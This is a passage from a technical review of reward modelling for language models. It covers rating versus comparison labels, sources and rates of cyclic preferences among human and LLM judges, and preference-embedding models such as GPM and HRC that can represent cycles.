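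Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging reward models brings the policy's true reward closer to the ideal, with a gap that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of models. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero. There is no particular reason to expect this when no label compares long answers with short ones, since all the models could share a tendency to favour short answers.

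Their preferred remedy is to collect information about how much better one answer is than another. That alone would not fix the offset between long and short answers. If judges said "much better" or "slightly better" but compared long answers only with long ones and short only with short, raising every short answer's reward by the same amount would fit their judgements equally well. A developer could ask judges to compare some long answers with short ones, which raises connectivity, or to rate answers on a fixed scale.

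### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

When judges give ratings, the developer trains the reward model to predict them, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the judge's rating. A rating scale has a fixed zero, so the developer can compare scores across prompts, and long and short answers get scores on the same scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* uses a helpfulness scale from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful).

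Ratings don't solve the problem of cycles, because they still give each answer one number. If the judge who counts criteria rated the three ice answers, her ratings would be consistent and wouldn't show the cycle in her choices.

The NVIDIA researchers started with the prompts in an existing dataset, HelpSteer2, each of which had two answers. Three to five annotators usually worked on each prompt. They rated both answers for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose one of six options, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". A seventh option was for when neither answer was valid. Annotators couldn't call the two answers equally good. They saw both answers while rating, so their ratings may differ from those they would have given each answer alone.

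The researchers then cleaned the data by averaging the three most similar preferences for each prompt. They removed the 10% of prompts on which even those three differed too much, and the 22% of samples for which the average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the 0.88 is for the pairs that were easiest to agree on. The cleaning would probably have removed a pair like A and B, on which judges split because one values accuracy and another clarity.

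Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer, so the comparisons captured differences that the five-point scale missed.

The researchers used both kinds of label to train reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tried three losses for comparisons. The first was the standard loss, and the second required a larger gap between the rewards when the preference was stronger. The third multiplied the standard loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher reward.

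| Training labels and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, larger gap for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the standard loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

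The researchers concluded that the format of the labels doesn't matter much, as long as training uses all the information in them. The best model trained on ratings alone and the best trained on comparisons alone differed by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance with about 3,000 tasks. Training on both kinds of label gave the best result, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised it to 94.1.

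RewardBench only tests whether a model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure whether scores are comparable across prompts, which is the main advantage of ratings. It also can't show whether a model handles cyclic preferences, because each task is a single pair.

Multiplying the loss by the strength also means that the gap between two rewards no longer shows how often judges prefer one response to the other, because it has the same effect as repeating the strong preferences in the data. Suppose half the judges think that A is much better than B, and the other half think that B is slightly better. The standard loss gives A and B equal rewards. If "much better" has three times the strength of "slightly better", the multiplied loss puts A ahead by 1.10.

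The best model was first trained to predict ratings between 0 and 4. After comparison training and the extrapolation step, its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.50 to 2.65. The comparison loss depends only on differences between scores, so nothing in the later training kept them on the original scale. A developer who wanted both the more accurate ranking and the fixed scale would have to keep some ratings in the loss throughout training.

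## Where cycles in preferences come from and how often they occur

Suppose a developer collects one label for each pair of ice answers and finds that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. At least three things could have produced those labels:

- Noise: the judge has a clear ranking but makes mistakes, or she sees no difference and guesses.
- Several criteria: the judge follows a fixed rule, such as counting criteria, and would give the same labels again.
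- Disagreement: the labels come from several judges whose rankings are consistent but different.

Collecting more labels helps to tell these apart. Any ranking of answers A, B and C agrees with one or two of the results "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". So if every judgement comes from some ranking, the chances of these three results must add up to between 1 and 2. This holds however many judges there are and however much they disagree, and also for a single judge whose ranking changes from day to day.

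| Who judges | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge who guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| One noisy judge, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 1.58 |
| Three judges, each with a single criterion | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| One judge who counts criteria | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

A total above 2 shows that some judgements don't come from a ranking. A total of 2 or less doesn't show that they all do, because a judge who counts criteria but often makes mistakes could also produce such a total.

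The test works only if the same group judges all three pairs, but labelling projects often give different pairs to different people. If the judge who cares about accuracy labelled A against B, the one who cares about clarity labelled B against C, and the one who cares about brevity labelled C against A, the total would be 3 even though each judge is consistent.

### Noise and fixed rules

Noise alone produces many cycles when each pair has only one label. The three labels for a triple of responses have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge who guesses at random produces a cycle one time in four. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 has a definite ranking, but her labels still form a cycle 13% of the time. With rewards of 4, 2 and 0, they do so about 3% of the time. Cycles in a tenth of such triples are therefore consistent with a scalar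 reward.

Taking the majority of three labels for each pair would cut the 13% to about 6% if the mistakes are independent. They may not be, because a language model that misreads an answer once will often misread it the same way again, and repeating the question then makes the mistake look like a firm preference.

Some developers treat every cycle as noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that repeatedly trains a reward model, checks it against human-verified labels, and looks for more examples like the ones it got wrong. If a cycle in the raw labels contradicts the verified model, the pipeline corrects those labels or gives them less weight. This makes sense if the cycle came from mistakes, but if it came from a fixed rule or real disagreement, the pipeline removes a preference that people have.

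Answers that could produce a cycle through several criteria are easy to find. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) finds them in UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers to each prompt, each scored on several qualities, such as honesty and truthfulness. The researchers picked three answers that each beat the next on a different quality, with the third beating the first, and labelled each pair by the quality that gave the cycle. Because they chose the quality for each pair, the result doesn't show how often a real judge's preferences would form such a cycle.

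### Condorcet's paradox

Consistent voters can produce a cyclic majority, as the three single-minded judges do. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

Suppose three judges each rank three answers at random. Each judge has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations. A majority vote produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A only if each of these three results gets at least two votes, which takes six votes in all. One ranking can support at most two of the results, so each judge must support exactly two and miss a different one. This happens only when the judges hold the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A,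 B, one each, which can be assigned in six ways. The opposite cycle can also occur in six ways, so a cycle arises by chance in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%.

When judges rank three options at random, the chance of a majority cycle rises to about 8.8% as the number of judges becomes very large. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) instead let the share of the population holding each of the six rankings vary at random, and majorities formed a cycle for about 6% of the possible combinations of shares.

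Real judges don't rank at random, and some patterns of disagreement can't produce a cycle. Suppose judges disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each prefers answers closer to her own ideal length. For any three answers, no judge ranks the middle-length one last. But a majority cycle requires each answer to come last for at least one judge, so an odd number of these judges can't produce one. The economist Duncan Black made this point about committees in 1948. The ice judges can form a cycle because they disagree about accuracy, clarity and brevity at once, and each answer is worst on one of these qualities.

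### Why cycles become likely among many answers

Liu and colleagues study the case of many more than three answers. They require only that a reward model give the higher reward to whichever of two answers the majority prefers. The size of the gap between rewards doesn't matter, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. They prove that, when there are no exact ties, such rewards exist if and only if majority preferences contain no cycle.

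If there is a cycle of any length, there is a cycle of three answers. In a longer cycle, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on back to the first. If the third answer beats the first, these three form a cycle. If the first beats the third, dropping the second leaves a cycle that is one answer shorter. Repeating this eventually gives a cycle of three.

Their main result about cycles concerns m labelers who independently rank n answers, with every ranking equally likely. If m and n are both at least 3, then

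P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

If three labelers rank 300 answers, the answers can be split into 100 separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle (the 12 in 216 from before), and the groups are independent, so the chance that all 100 avoid a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. For 30 answers, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. The true chance of a cycle is higher in both cases, because this calculation ignores triples that mix answers from different groups.

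A second version of the theorem allows some answers to be better than others. Each answer has a positive weight, and each labeler ranks the answers from first to last by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The conclusion still holds if every weight lies between two fixed positive numbers, although the constants now depend on those numbers and on the number of labelers.

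### How far the theorem applies to real labelling

In this second version, the population that the labelers come from has no cycles. If two answers have weights λ₁ and λ₂, a labeler draws the first answer before the second with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), regardless of the other answers. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight, so a scalar reward gives the population's exact preference probabilities.

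The cycles come from asking a limited number of labelers. For example, suppose the ice answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Most labelers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, but the majority in a panel of three sometimes differs from the population's by chance, and the panel's majorities form a cycle about 1.1% of the time. As the number of answers grows while the weights stay within fixed limits, more and more answers have nearly equal weights, and a panel's preferences among them are determined by chance. With a fixed set of answers, adding labelers makes the cycles disappear, provided that the weights differ.

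If all the weights are equal, cycles don't go away with more labelers, but they matter less. With 10,001 labelers ranking at random, a typical majority would be under 51%. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would predict 50%, which would typically be off by less than one percentage point.

So the theorem is strong evidence that no scalar reward can match every majority vote of a fixed panel on a long list of answers, but much weaker evidence that the preferences of a large population are cyclic. Cycles in a large population require lasting differences between people, like those between the three single-minded judges. A population divided equally among their three rankings has the same cycle whether it has three people or three million. The theorem's labelers have no such differences, because each one draws a ranking from the same distribution.

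Real labelers also differ from the theorem's in the other direction. They often follow shared written instructions, which push them toward the same ranking. The theorem's limits on the weights give even the worst answer some fixed minimum chance of beating the best, which is implausible when one answer is gibberish.

The assumption that each prompt has many answers is more realistic for the policy than for the data. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers to a prompt, and one cycle among them is enough to satisfy the theorem. Training data usually contain far fewer answers per prompt. The pairs in HelpSteer2 can't contain a cycle, and neither can any single ranking by an InstructGPT contractor.

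A cycle among some of the answers also needn't affect which answer is best. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, in which the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats all of them. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. A reward model can still give it the highest reward, however it ranks the other three. But under the same assumptions as before, Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. With three labelers, the probability that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

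### Cycles among language models that act as judges

Most measurements of how often cycles occur in practice are of language models' judgements, because it's much cheaper to have a model judge every pair than a person.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three models as judges of answers to questions that need several sentences to answer. They showed each model a question and two answers, asked three times at temperature zero which answer was better, and took the majority choice. The judgements broke transitivity at a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

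It isn't clear what these rates are percentages of. Jahan and colleagues check whether a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the judge picks B over both A and C, they call the triple "not testable", since the third comparison can't complete a cycle. A judge who guessed would form cycles in half of the testable triples but only a quarter of all triples. The paper reports neither the number of triples nor whether the rates leave out the untestable ones. If they do, and the choice of which answer to label B is arbitrary, the rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

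The dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, but the paper gives no violation rate for people. Most of the preferences come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments that counts one comment as preferred to another if it was written later and still got a higher score. These preferences can't form a cycle because the preferred comment always has the higher score, so they couldn't be used to measure a violation rate.

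*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used Llama 3 models as judges on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and varied the order of the answers to reduce the effect of position. The 8-billion-parameter model's judgements were intransitive 10.8% of the time overall, and 8.5% of the time when it judged how well an answer followed instructions.

The order in which answers are shown matters a great deal for small models. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, showed each pair to the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. They combined the two judgements either by taking the judge's pick each time, with a tie if the picks differed, or by averaging the probabilities the judge gave each answer and picking the answer with the higher average. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with six answers to each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning in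 writing before choosing, broke transitivity in 23.4% of triples with the first method and 4.0% with the second.

Much of that 23.4% probably comes from ties rather than cycles. Wang and colleagues also count a triple as intransitive if A beats B and B ties with C but A doesn't beat C. A judge that changes its pick when the answers swap places produces many ties, which can make a triple count as intransitive without a cycle. Ties are rare when we average the probabilities, so the 4.0% is a better guide to how often cycles occur.

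| Judge | Test | Share that broke transitivity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench, picks combined | 21.8–23.4% | Wang and colleagues |
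| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench, probabilities averaged | 2.3–4.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench, picks combined | 2.2–2.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench, probabilities averaged | 0.3–0.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Nectar, probabilities averaged | 2.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The MT-Bench ranges cover judging with and without written reasoning. The higher figure in each range comes from judging with reasoning, so reasoning made both judges less transitive even though it also made them more accurate at this task.

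Even when few triples are intransitive, many prompts can have a cycle. Nectar has seven answers to each prompt, which make 35 triples. If 2% of triples are intransitive, the average prompt has 0.7 intransitive triples.

GPT-4o was more transitive than the smaller Llama model, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a similar trend across 20 models tested on material from Quora, a question-and-answer site. More capable models formed fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Models that favour whichever option appears first or second account for some of this. Without the six that did so most strongly, the correlation was −0.60, and the correlation between the models' ranks fell to −0.43, which could be due to chance with 14 models. The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so if the trend is real, newer models probably produce fewer cycles than the table suggests.

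We can't tell from these rates where the cycles come from. If the answers are fairly close in quality, a judge who ranks them by a scalar reward with some noise would produce cycles at about the same rate, 5% or 10%. To rule out noise as the source, we need many judgements of each pair.

### Whether one model holds several rankings

Chawla and colleagues collected repeated judgements from seven open-weight models with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two American cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings of the question, both orders of presentation and several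 samples for each combination. The researchers labelled the options with random letters in case a model preferred one letter to another.

They then tested whether any single set of scores, plus independent noise on each item, could have produced the results. If so, the win rates should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, apart from sampling error. For each triple, they measured how far A's win rate over C fell short of the larger of A's win rate over B and B's over C. They compared the average shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated datasets in which a single ordering was true.

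The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. This remained true within a single wording and order of presentation, so differences in wording or order do not explain the result. The excess ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Not all of these failures were cycles, because win rates can break strong stochastic transitivity even when there is a clear majority order. Some were cycles, though. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The average shortfall doesn't show how common cycles were.

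The test also rules out less than it may seem to, because its simulations assume that the win rate between two items depends only on the difference between their average win rates, which is an approximation. The test also assumes that the noise on each item is independent of the noise on the others, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could be mistaken for several orderings.

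Their own explanation is that a model holds several consistent rankings and uses a different one on different occasions, much as a group does when its members take turns to answer. They express this as a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each ranking k has its own scores θ and a weight π, and the weights add up to 1. The chance that item i beats item j is

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)],

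where αₖ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and tosses a coin.

A mixture can reproduce the pooled ice preferences. If each of the three single-minded judges' rankings has a weight of 1/3 and the gaps between their scores are large, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A about two times in three. Each ranking in the mixture is consistent, so it can satisfy at most two of these three preferences, and their chances add up to at most 2. No mixture can therefore reproduce the judge who counts criteria, because she always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which gives a total of 3.

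Chawla and colleagues measure how many rankings a model needs with an effective number, which equals 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. For the moral dilemmas, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 1.9 for Gemma 3 12B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and about 2.6 for human choices from the original Moral Machine experiment. The main human ranking, with 59% of the weight, favoured protecting children and pregnant women. The next, with 26%, favoured protecting doctors, executives and people who obeyed the traffic signals. The human choices came from many people, so this fits the idea that a group can consist of judges who are each consistent but disagree with one another.

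In factual tasks, the separate rankings seem to reflect confusion more than different values. For example, Denver is the nineteenth-largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its main one. Triples that included Denver broke strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%.

Several things weaken the case for the mixture explanation. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of rankings was 1.0, but these combinations also had excess failures of transitivity. One of the largest excesses was 0.077, for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. Something other than several rankings must have caused those failures. The researchers allowed at most five rankings, and three of the estimates were between 4.5 and 4.9. These estimates may be inaccurate, because the method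 was less reliable at recovering five rankings from simulated data. The fitting procedure also had convergence problems in four combinations.

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the mixture predicts new choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. They held back a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted both to the rest, and predicted the results for the held-back pairs. The mixture did as well or better in most cases. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. For jokes, the extra rankings therefore did little to improve predictions, even though five of the seven models appeared to need more than one ranking.

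### Cycles in one person's choices

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on individual people in 1969. He offered students choices between gambles. Across the gambles, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see.

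When two gambles were next to each other in the series, some students mostly chose the one with the larger prize. When the gambles were at opposite ends of the series, the difference in the chance of winning was obvious, and these students chose the one with the better chance, so their preferences formed a cycle. Their rule resembles the one about errors and length that gave a cycle for drafts P, Q and R.

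Tversky selected eight of eighteen students because they showed signs of cyclic preferences in a preliminary session. His experiment therefore shows that some people can have such preferences, but not what proportion of people do.

Later work has cast doubt on even this evidence. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that researchers had often mistaken changing preferences for cyclic ones. A person who ranks the gambles differently on different days can produce win rates that form a cycle, even if every ranking she uses is transitive. But transitive rankings cannot make the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to more than 2, so the researchers tested whether the sum exceeded that limit. They ran a similar experiment in which each participant made the same choices many times, and found that changing but transitive rankings could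 account for nearly all the participants' choices.

This leaves little evidence that individual people often have fixed cyclic preferences, at least about gambles. The implications for answers from a language model are less clear. A gamble has two numerical features, while a paragraph about ice has many features of different kinds, and a judge has to decide which ones matter. She therefore has more opportunities to switch criteria from one pair to the next. But a judge who has read all three answers may form an overall impression of each and stick to it.

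The direct test for cycles would be to have one person judge every pair among several answers to the same prompt more than once. None of the studies described here did this. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences to test models against.

The experiment wouldn't need many judgements from each person. Suppose a judge counts criteria but picks the wrong answer 10% of the time. Her three chances would add up to 2.7. With 20 judgements of each pair, the standard error of the total would be about 0.12, so it would be easy to tell her from a judge whose rankings change but are always consistent, since that judge's total can't exceed 2. Memory is a harder problem. If she recognises a pair about ice and repeats her earlier choice, a guess will look like a firm preference, so the sessions would have to be far apart, with many other questions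 in between.

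## Reward models that score pairs of answers

A scalar reward model scores one answer at a time, while a pair preference model reads a prompt and two answers together and predicts which answer a judge would prefer. The pair model's predictions don't have to come from separate scores for each answer, so it can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Pair preference models take a lot of compute to run, and they often change their predictions when the two answers swap places. Some newer models read each answer separately, as a scalar reward model does, but give it several numbers. These models can represent cycles with almost no extra compute, and they do slightly better on standard benchmarks. The benchmark gains probably have little to do with cycles, because the benchmarks don't contain any.

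### Reading both answers at once

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build a pair preference model. One is to join the prompt and both answers into a single text, with markers between them, and train a classifier on the network's state at the last token. The other is to put the answers into a written instruction that asks for the output 1 or 2, and train one of the network's output scores to equal the log-odds that the first answer wins.

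Reading both answers together lets the network use one to check the other. For example, answer B's wrong figure about ice is easier to detect beside an answer that gets it right. The other answer can also change which criteria matter, as Temkin thinks it does for judgements of value. A pair preference model therefore makes neither of the assumptions behind a scalar reward.

Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 runs of a pair preference model, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the example of a reinforcement learning run in which the policy generates ten answers to each prompt. A scalar reward model would run ten times per prompt, and a pair preference model 45 times. With 100 answers, the figures would be 100 and 4,950.

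A developer can reduce the number of runs by sorting the answers or holding a tournament, which *PaTaRM* (2025) describes as the usual way to rank answers with such a model. A knockout among 100 answers takes only 99 comparisons but, like Temkin's method for choosing a car, it relies on transitive preferences. She could instead compare every answer with a single reference, but *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for visual generation, warns that the rewards then depend on the chosen comparison partners. For the ice answers, the choice of reference determines the ranking. With A as the reference, the order is C, A, B, because C beats A and B loses to A. With B as the reference, the order is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A.

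The order of the answers also matters. Most language models process text from left to right, so the network can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Developers shuffle the answers during training to reduce this effect, but Zhang and colleagues say the predictions remain highly asymmetric.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured the effect of answer order by testing models on the same pairs in different orders. On one test of instruction following, RRM-7B picked the better answer 75.8% of the time with one ordering and 29.6% with another. If those were opposite orders, its average accuracy was 52.7%, barely above chance. Another model, RM-R1-7B, scored 81.8% and 69.9% on a different test. The paper's own model was much more stable across orderings.

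Running the model on both orders and combining the scores removes the inconsistency. If f(y₁, y₂) is the log-odds that the model gives to the answer it reads first, then ½[f(y₁, y₂) − f(y₂, y₁)] changes sign when the answers swap, as log-odds should. But comparing every pair of ten answers this way takes 90 runs, and if the model's choices depend mostly on position, the combined score will contain little information about the answers.

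### An arrow for each answer

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model, or GPM, avoids both problems. It reads each answer separately and gives it a preference embedding, a list of several numbers. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds that y₁ beats y₂ are

s(y₁, y₂) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Swapping the answers changes only the sign of s, so their order doesn't affect the judgement, and an answer compared with itself always scores 0. A product with this property is called skew-symmetric. The language model runs once per answer, and the remaining arithmetic takes almost no compute.

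We can draw each answer as an arrow from the origin to the point (a, b). The score for a pair is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle measured anticlockwise from the first arrow to the second. An answer beats any answer whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, and loses to any whose arrow is less than half a turn clockwise.

In the version that Zhang and colleagues trained, every arrow has length 1, and the network multiplies the score by a number λ that depends only on the prompt. The three ice answers fit if their arrows are 120 degrees apart:

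| Answer | a | b | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 120° |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 240° |

The score for A over B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, and the scores for B over C and C over A are the same. With λ = 0.8, each becomes 0.69, the log-odds of a 2/3 probability of being preferred. The model therefore reproduces the preference probabilities that no scalar rewards could.

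A larger λ represents a more decisive judge. With λ = 5, each answer beats the next 98.7% of the time, which is close to how the judge who counts criteria behaves. No mixture of rankings can produce these preferences.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case of this formula in which b = 1 for every answer and a is the reward r, so a₁b₂ − b₁a₂ = r₁ − r₂. All the arrows then end on the same horizontal line above the origin. A cycle needs arrows that go all the way round the origin, so the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent one.

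Giving every vector length 1 makes it harder to reproduce Bradley–Terry rewards, because the vector (r, 1) gets longer as r moves away from zero. With two numbers per answer, the scores around a loop of three different vectors never add up to zero, as Bradley–Terry reward differences would. The model can therefore only approximate those rewards, by keeping the vectors close together and scaling up the scores with a large λ. With four numbers per answer, it can reproduce any finite set of rewards exactly, because a spare number can bring each vector's length up to 1.

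*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the mathematics of these models to a classical theory that generalises von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory to allow cyclic preferences.

### What more numbers can represent

A GPM can give each answer several pairs of numbers, where each pair is an arrow in its own plane. Each plane has its own λ, and the total score is the sum of the scores from all the planes.

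Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per answer are enough to reproduce any table of log-odds among n answers, however cyclic. Their construction works like this:

1. Give each answer a plane of its own.
2. In answer A's plane, set a = 1 for A and a = 0 for every other answer.
3. In the same plane, set b = 0 for A. For every other answer, set b to half the log-odds that A beats it.
4. When we compare A with B, A's plane contributes half of the log-odds that A beats B, and B's plane contributes the other half. All other planes contribute nothing, because a = 0 there for both answers.

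A second theorem shows that n numbers per answer are enough when n is even.

The theorem is relevant to the dispute between Temkin and Muñoz. For a finite set of answers, a table of preference probabilities can't establish that an answer's value depends on which answer it is compared with, because some fixed list of numbers for each answer will always reproduce the table.

It shows less about what a trained model can do, since the construction amounts to copying out the whole table. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used between two and eight numbers per answer. Longer lists add free numbers gradually. Here is the count for ten answers, if the arrows can have any length:

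| Numbers per answer | Free numbers to fit 45 log-odds |
|---|---|
| One (Bradley–Terry) | 9 |
| Two | 17 |
| Four | 30 |
| Six | 39 |
| Eight | 44 |
| Ten | 45 |

Several planes are useful even when there is no cycle. Neither scalar rewards nor ranges of numbers could represent the judgements about A, B and their improved versions, E and G respectively. A GPM with four numbers per answer can represent them if A and E have arrows only in its first plane and B and G only in its second. E then beats A and G beats B, but every comparison between the two pairs is an even split.

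Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes may capture different qualities, such as helpfulness or creativity. But ordinary labels don't assign a quality to any plane, and turning every arrow in a plane by the same angle doesn't change the predictions, so we can't read one of the numbers as a score for accuracy, for example.

### An answer that beats the whole cycle

Suppose the policy writes a fourth answer, D, that is accurate, clear and brief, and every judge prefers it to A, B and C. D is a Condorcet winner, so a scalar reward model can still rank it first, even though it can't represent the cycle among the other three. A GPM with two numbers per answer can represent that cycle, but it can't also score D above all three.

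D cannot beat all three. To do so, it would need A, B and C to lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, but their arrows are 120 degrees apart, so no half turn contains all of them. The three arrows also add up to zero, so D's scores against A, B and C add up to zero whatever arrow we give it, and if D beats A and B, it must lose to C.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that no answer can beat every answer in a cycle when each answer has two numbers, and that four numbers can be enough to make this possible. The two extra numbers give an arrow in a second plane. A, B and C all get the same arrow there, which doesn't affect the comparisons between them. D gets an arrow only in the second plane, a quarter turn clockwise from theirs, so it beats all three.

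The paper also claims that for any fixed number of planes, some cycle leaves no room for an answer like D. Its proof uses a cycle with identical arrows in every plane. This doesn't establish the claim, because longer arrows in one plane could give the same scores and leave another plane free for D. The claim can still hold for a cycle whose exact scores need every plane, but a developer could then add another plane to make room for D.

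### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes a model that has a scalar reward as well as an arrow. In its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, or HRC, the log-odds that y₁ beats y₂ are

r(y₁) − r(y₂) + λ(a₁b₂ − b₁a₂).

The model uses Singh and Davidov's split of the scores into a part that rewards can produce and a cyclic part. Each answer's reward is its average score against all the answers, including itself. The cyclic part is what remains of each pair's score after subtracting the difference between the two answers' rewards.

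Suppose D beats each of the other ice answers 90% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.20. D's average score is 1.65. A, B and C each average −0.55, since their wins and losses within the cycle cancel. The gap of 2.20 between D's reward and the others' accounts for all of D's wins, so the cyclic part contains only the cycle among A, B and C.

An HRC with one plane can't match these figures exactly, because it also gives D an arrow of length 1, which must point in some direction. If D's arrow points the same way as A's, D still beats A 90% of the time, B 95% of the time and C 82% of the time. A larger reward for D would raise all three percentages.

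Singh and Davidov calculate how strong the ranking must be to hide a cycle. Suppose that the rewards of A, B and C fall in equal steps of α, and that the cyclic part adds β to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. A beats C when α > β/2, and strong stochastic transitivity holds when α > 2β. In the ice example β is 0.69, so reward steps of more than 0.35 would give a majority order without a cycle.

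The two parts of a trained HRC may overlap. The arrows produce a purely cyclic score only if they average to zero, but in the researchers' trained 2-billion-parameter model the average arrow was about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, where 1 would mean that every arrow points the same way. The arrows therefore probably contained part of the ranking, so r alone probably isn't the model's overall ranking.

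A developer could correct this without changing any prediction. For each prompt, she would add each answer's score against the average arrow to that answer's reward, and then subtract the average arrow from every arrow.

HRC is a kind of GPM in which one plane holds only r and a constant. A GPM with one more plane and free arrow lengths can represent anything HRC can. HRC's advantage is that it has a built-in component for a ranking, so training doesn't have to discover one.

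### Results on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on preference cycles. They built these from UltraFeedback by labelling each pair according to whichever quality completed the cycle, which produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each dataset for 50 passes and tested it on other pairs from the same dataset.

| Qualities in the cycle | Bradley–Terry | GPM |
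|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
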